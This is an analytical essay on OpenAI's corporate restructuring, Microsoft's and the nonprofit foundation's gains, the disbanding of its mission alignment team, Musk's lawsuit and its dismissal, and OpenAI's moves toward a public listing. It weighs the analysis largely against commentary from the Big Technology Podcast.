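Chan Loui's doubt about control was justified, though. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. Delaware required the nonprofit to have a second director without a seat on that board within a year, but even then most of the nonprofit's directors would be supervising a company they also ran.

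### Who gained from the deal

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Altman received no shares, although a 7% stake had been discussed a year earlier.

At an event soon afterwards, OpenAI said the change simplified its structure and reinforced its commitment to the mission. Investors had more practical reasons to like it, since the corporation could now issue ordinary shares. Nolan (2025) reported that this was considered critical to raising the billions OpenAI needed for models and data centers. SoftBank had made $22.5 billion of its investment conditional on the restructuring.

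Microsoft did very well. Its stake in OpenAI, for which it had put in about $13 billion, was now worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from it. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to buy from others. The notes for that week's Friday edition describe Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's handling of OpenAI as a "wise" maneuver, but they don't show whether this was Roy's view or Kantrowitz's.

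It is harder to say whether the Foundation gained. Its $130 billion made it one of the richest charities in the world, at least on paper, and it promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. But it gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps. It got a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion. That restores some of the claim in the case the caps were designed for. How much depends on the number of extra shares, which OpenAI didn't announce.

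### AGI as a goal, and the comparison with Facebook

The notes for 31 October also include the question "Is AGI dead?" The new agreement with Microsoft gave some grounds for asking it. The nonprofit's board had been able to cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Now an independent panel of experts has to confirm such a declaration, and Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they are AGI. Confirmation would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

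OpenAI was still pursuing the goal. On the day the restructuring took effect, Altman said the company wanted to build an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets are easier to check than "AGI", which may be one reason to prefer them.

Roy did talk about AGI in the 10 July Friday edition of Big Technology Podcast, *OpenAI Finally Ships Its Superapp, Meta’s AI Price War* (2026). He argued that large companies need AI products built around their own data and departments, and that this favors specialized suppliers over OpenAI and Anthropic. Kantrowitz, who had already asked him to make the point without advertising WRITER, replied as an AI laboratory might, saying that once a model becomes AGI, it will do the specialized work with very little help and nobody will need the extra software.

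Roy accepted that this could happen. He recalled that two years earlier people had to set up a separate tool to get a model to read a PDF, and now models did it unaided. He thought the question would be central to "who wins and who loses" over the next year or two. So he treated AGI at least partly as a commercial bet that might put companies like his own out of business, and didn't bring up whether it would benefit humanity.

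The comparison with Facebook can't be traced to Roy. The October notes include the heading "OpenAI has become Facebook, kinda", and the next heading is about OpenAI employees who didn't want to be "engagement farmers", or people who design products to keep users hooked. The headings fit a report that month by The Information, which found that about a fifth of OpenAI's staff had come from Facebook's owner, Meta. People who worked at Meta may well bring its methods with them, but where someone used to work is only indirect evidence of what they will build.

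Stronger evidence came in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned and argued in The New York Times that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what they had shared. Roy was less worried about advertising a month later, when he counted it among the ways OpenAI could earn money from its hundreds of millions of users. He was discussing which business OpenAI could win, so he may have had objections he didn't mention. The attorneys general's conditions offer little protection here. A chatbot that wastes people's time isn't obviously a safety problem, so the directors may balance the harm against the revenue.

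### The mission alignment team

Altman put OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam in charge of a new mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day the for-profit plan became public and Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their departures. Achiam was to work across the company to keep its decisions and culture in line with the mission. The appointment looks like an attempt to reassure people on a bad day, although OpenAI may have planned it earlier.

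Achiam acted more independently than a public relations appointee would. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyers were using Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from small nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring. Achiam wrote publicly that this didn't seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

Four months later, in February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganization.

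Roy and Kantrowitz covered the news on 13 February with Adler as their guest. Adler had a particular reason to care, since he had argued in court that the mission needed the nonprofit's protection. The notes also list an Anthropic researcher's resignation and the risks of AI companionship, so the team was one part of a broader discussion of safety.

The closure was less serious than the end of the Superalignment team, which had been doing technical research on controlling very capable AI. Seven people working on culture and communication couldn't have made a model safe, and they had no power to delay one. But OpenAI's directors may now balance the mission against profit in some decisions, and somebody inside the company has to argue for the mission when they do. Achiam had shown that he would do that in public. It was no longer his job as chief futurist, though he could still do it.

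### Musk's claim

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed that the money was for a charitable purpose, that Altman and Brockman had broken this trust by building a business for private gain, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to remove both men and to award up to $150 billion, which he said should go to the nonprofit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

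The Friday edition of 1 May covered the first week of the trial. Its notes list the potential outcomes and Musk's testimony that distillation, training one AI model on the output of another, was standard industry practice. The testimony was awkward for Musk because his company xAI competes with OpenAI, but it did not bear directly on whether OpenAI had misused a gift.

The documents in the case helped both sides. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then turn it into a company a few months later. Musk could hardly have hoped for anything closer to an admission. But that year Musk had also wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI and own most of its shares. A jury could therefore believe that the founders had misled him and still doubt that he had ever insisted on a charity.

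### The texts and emails Roy discussed

A week later, on the Big Technology Podcast episode *The Unlikely Anthropic & SpaceX Marriage, OpenAI Trial Revelations* (2026), Roy and Kantrowitz read aloud the text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman. Roy asked to play Murati. The transcript doesn't label speakers, but context usually makes clear who is talking.

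Altman asked Murati, then interim chief executive, whether things were going well or badly, and she answered "directionally very bad". He asked to come in and talk to the directors, but they refused and wanted a new chief executive that night. Murati called their choice "rando Twitch guy", which delighted both hosts. She meant Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch and would lead OpenAI for about three days.

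A more important line in the exchange is Murati's statement that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The directors had given the public no examples, and it was unclear at the time whether they had any. Sutskever later testified in Musk's case that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, with much of the evidence coming from Murati. So the board did have a case and kept it from the staff. But Murati knew that case better than almost anyone and still signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which makes it less likely that a fuller explanation would have kept the other employees on the board's side.

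Roy seems to have been more interested in how it had ended. He was amazed that Altman, after such a stressful weekend, "appears to be firmly in control right now". Formally, the Foundation's directors control OpenAI and can dismiss Altman at any time. Roy was describing who has power in practice, and nothing since 2023 contradicts him.

The same conversation contains the only clue to what Roy thought after the board crisis. One of the two speakers, probably Kantrowitz, recalled that they had both agreed at the time that OpenAI's trouble was far from over because its structure still made it unstable. The other replied that they had said so before. This friendly recollection came two and a half years later, so it is weaker evidence than a recording from 2023 would be. It also doesn't cover the September 2024 plan, and without Roy's comments from that autumn, there is no way to tell whether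 the final result changed his mind.

The second set of documents were emails from 2018 in which Microsoft's executives discussed whether to fund OpenAI. Nadella couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. He noted that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of this and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. But he worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Microsoft's cloud service as it left.

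Roy loved that executives considering a huge investment were, in his reading, just worried about their image. "Everything is comms in the end", he said, meaning communications, or how a company looks to others.

He was partly right, since two of the executives did fear bad publicity. But Nadella's question was about research, and Scott's complaint was about whether the work would show off anything technically special in Microsoft's cloud, which are ordinary business concerns. The emails also date from a year before Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, and OpenAI didn't set up a company that could take investors' money until after they were written, so they can't show why Microsoft eventually invested. At the trial, they probably helped Microsoft most, because executives who weren't sure they wanted OpenAI at all seem unlikely to have been plotting to take over a charity.

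One of the hosts also predicted that Nadella would "fully throw OpenAI under the bus" when he testified the following Monday, and the other seems to have agreed. But Nadella had good reasons not to, because Microsoft was also a defendant and owned more than a quarter of OpenAI.

### Was Musk's lawsuit strategic?

Roy asked Kantrowitz whether Musk was really suing for the good of humanity, to keep nonprofit structures "intact and respectable". Kantrowitz said no. He thought Musk felt betrayed after investing $30 million in OpenAI.

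The smaller figure supported Roy's argument. He said such a sum meant nothing to Musk, so the lawsuit had to be "strategic". He then added that he didn't think the lawsuit was even about xAI, and that Musk disliked Altman much more than he disliked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. That is a different explanation, since Musk could have sued out of dislike without a strategic aim.

Kantrowitz had offered a more definite theory earlier in the show. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had just agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all reportedly preparing to go public. Kantrowitz suggested that if SpaceX listed first and a stronger Anthropic second, OpenAI would have to come third, with its reputation damaged by the trial. Roy had been skeptical about the data center deal, but he said this explanation made far more sense than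 the official one about demand for computing.

The theory fits some of what Musk did. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, an odd move for someone whose only aim was to keep the charity independent. His request that any damages go to the nonprofit is only slight evidence against the theory, since paying them would have hurt OpenAI just as badly. Roy's argument from the size of the gift is weaker, because people can feel betrayed over small sums, and Musk had also given OpenAI his name and helped recruit its first researchers.

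The claim that OpenAI's founders misused charitable gifts could also have been true even if the donor sued out of anger, jealousy or rivalry. Roy's view therefore explains why the case went to trial better than it explains who should have won.

### The verdict and the stock market

The jury took a couple of hours to reject Musk's claims on Monday 18 May, PBS reported. It found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. For his main claim, Musk had to show that he couldn't reasonably have discovered the wrong more than three years before he sued in August 2024. That was difficult because OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019, and Musk had publicly written in 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal.

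The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The verdict removed the threat to the restructuring and left the attorneys general to enforce the conditions they had negotiated.

It also cleared the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Altman had said on Big Technology Podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company, but by June OpenAI was taking steps towards a listing, according to *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Friday edition had discussed a listing in late May, in *Is OpenAI Ready To IPO?, The Datacenters in Space Myth*. Big Technology's notes for the episode include the questions of why OpenAI wanted to go public now and whether it was trying to do so before Anthropic.

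Roy had already asked much the same thing on 8 May. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion privately, several times more than any company had ever raised by going public. Kantrowitz suggested that the war in Iran had made the Gulf states, the richest remaining private investors, more cautious. Roy agreed completely, but a few minutes later, after he had taken in the size of the private round, he said the rush to go public made "even less sense" to him. He did think nobody wanted to be the third AI company to list, because the money might run out.

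Roy discussed the listing as a question of money and timing, but it would also affect the mission. Although the Foundation would still choose the directors, many more investors could sue them, whether for neglecting the mission or for giving up too much profit to serve it. Delaware law normally requires shareholders to own 2% of the shares to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are also enough, a tiny fraction of a company OpenAI's size.
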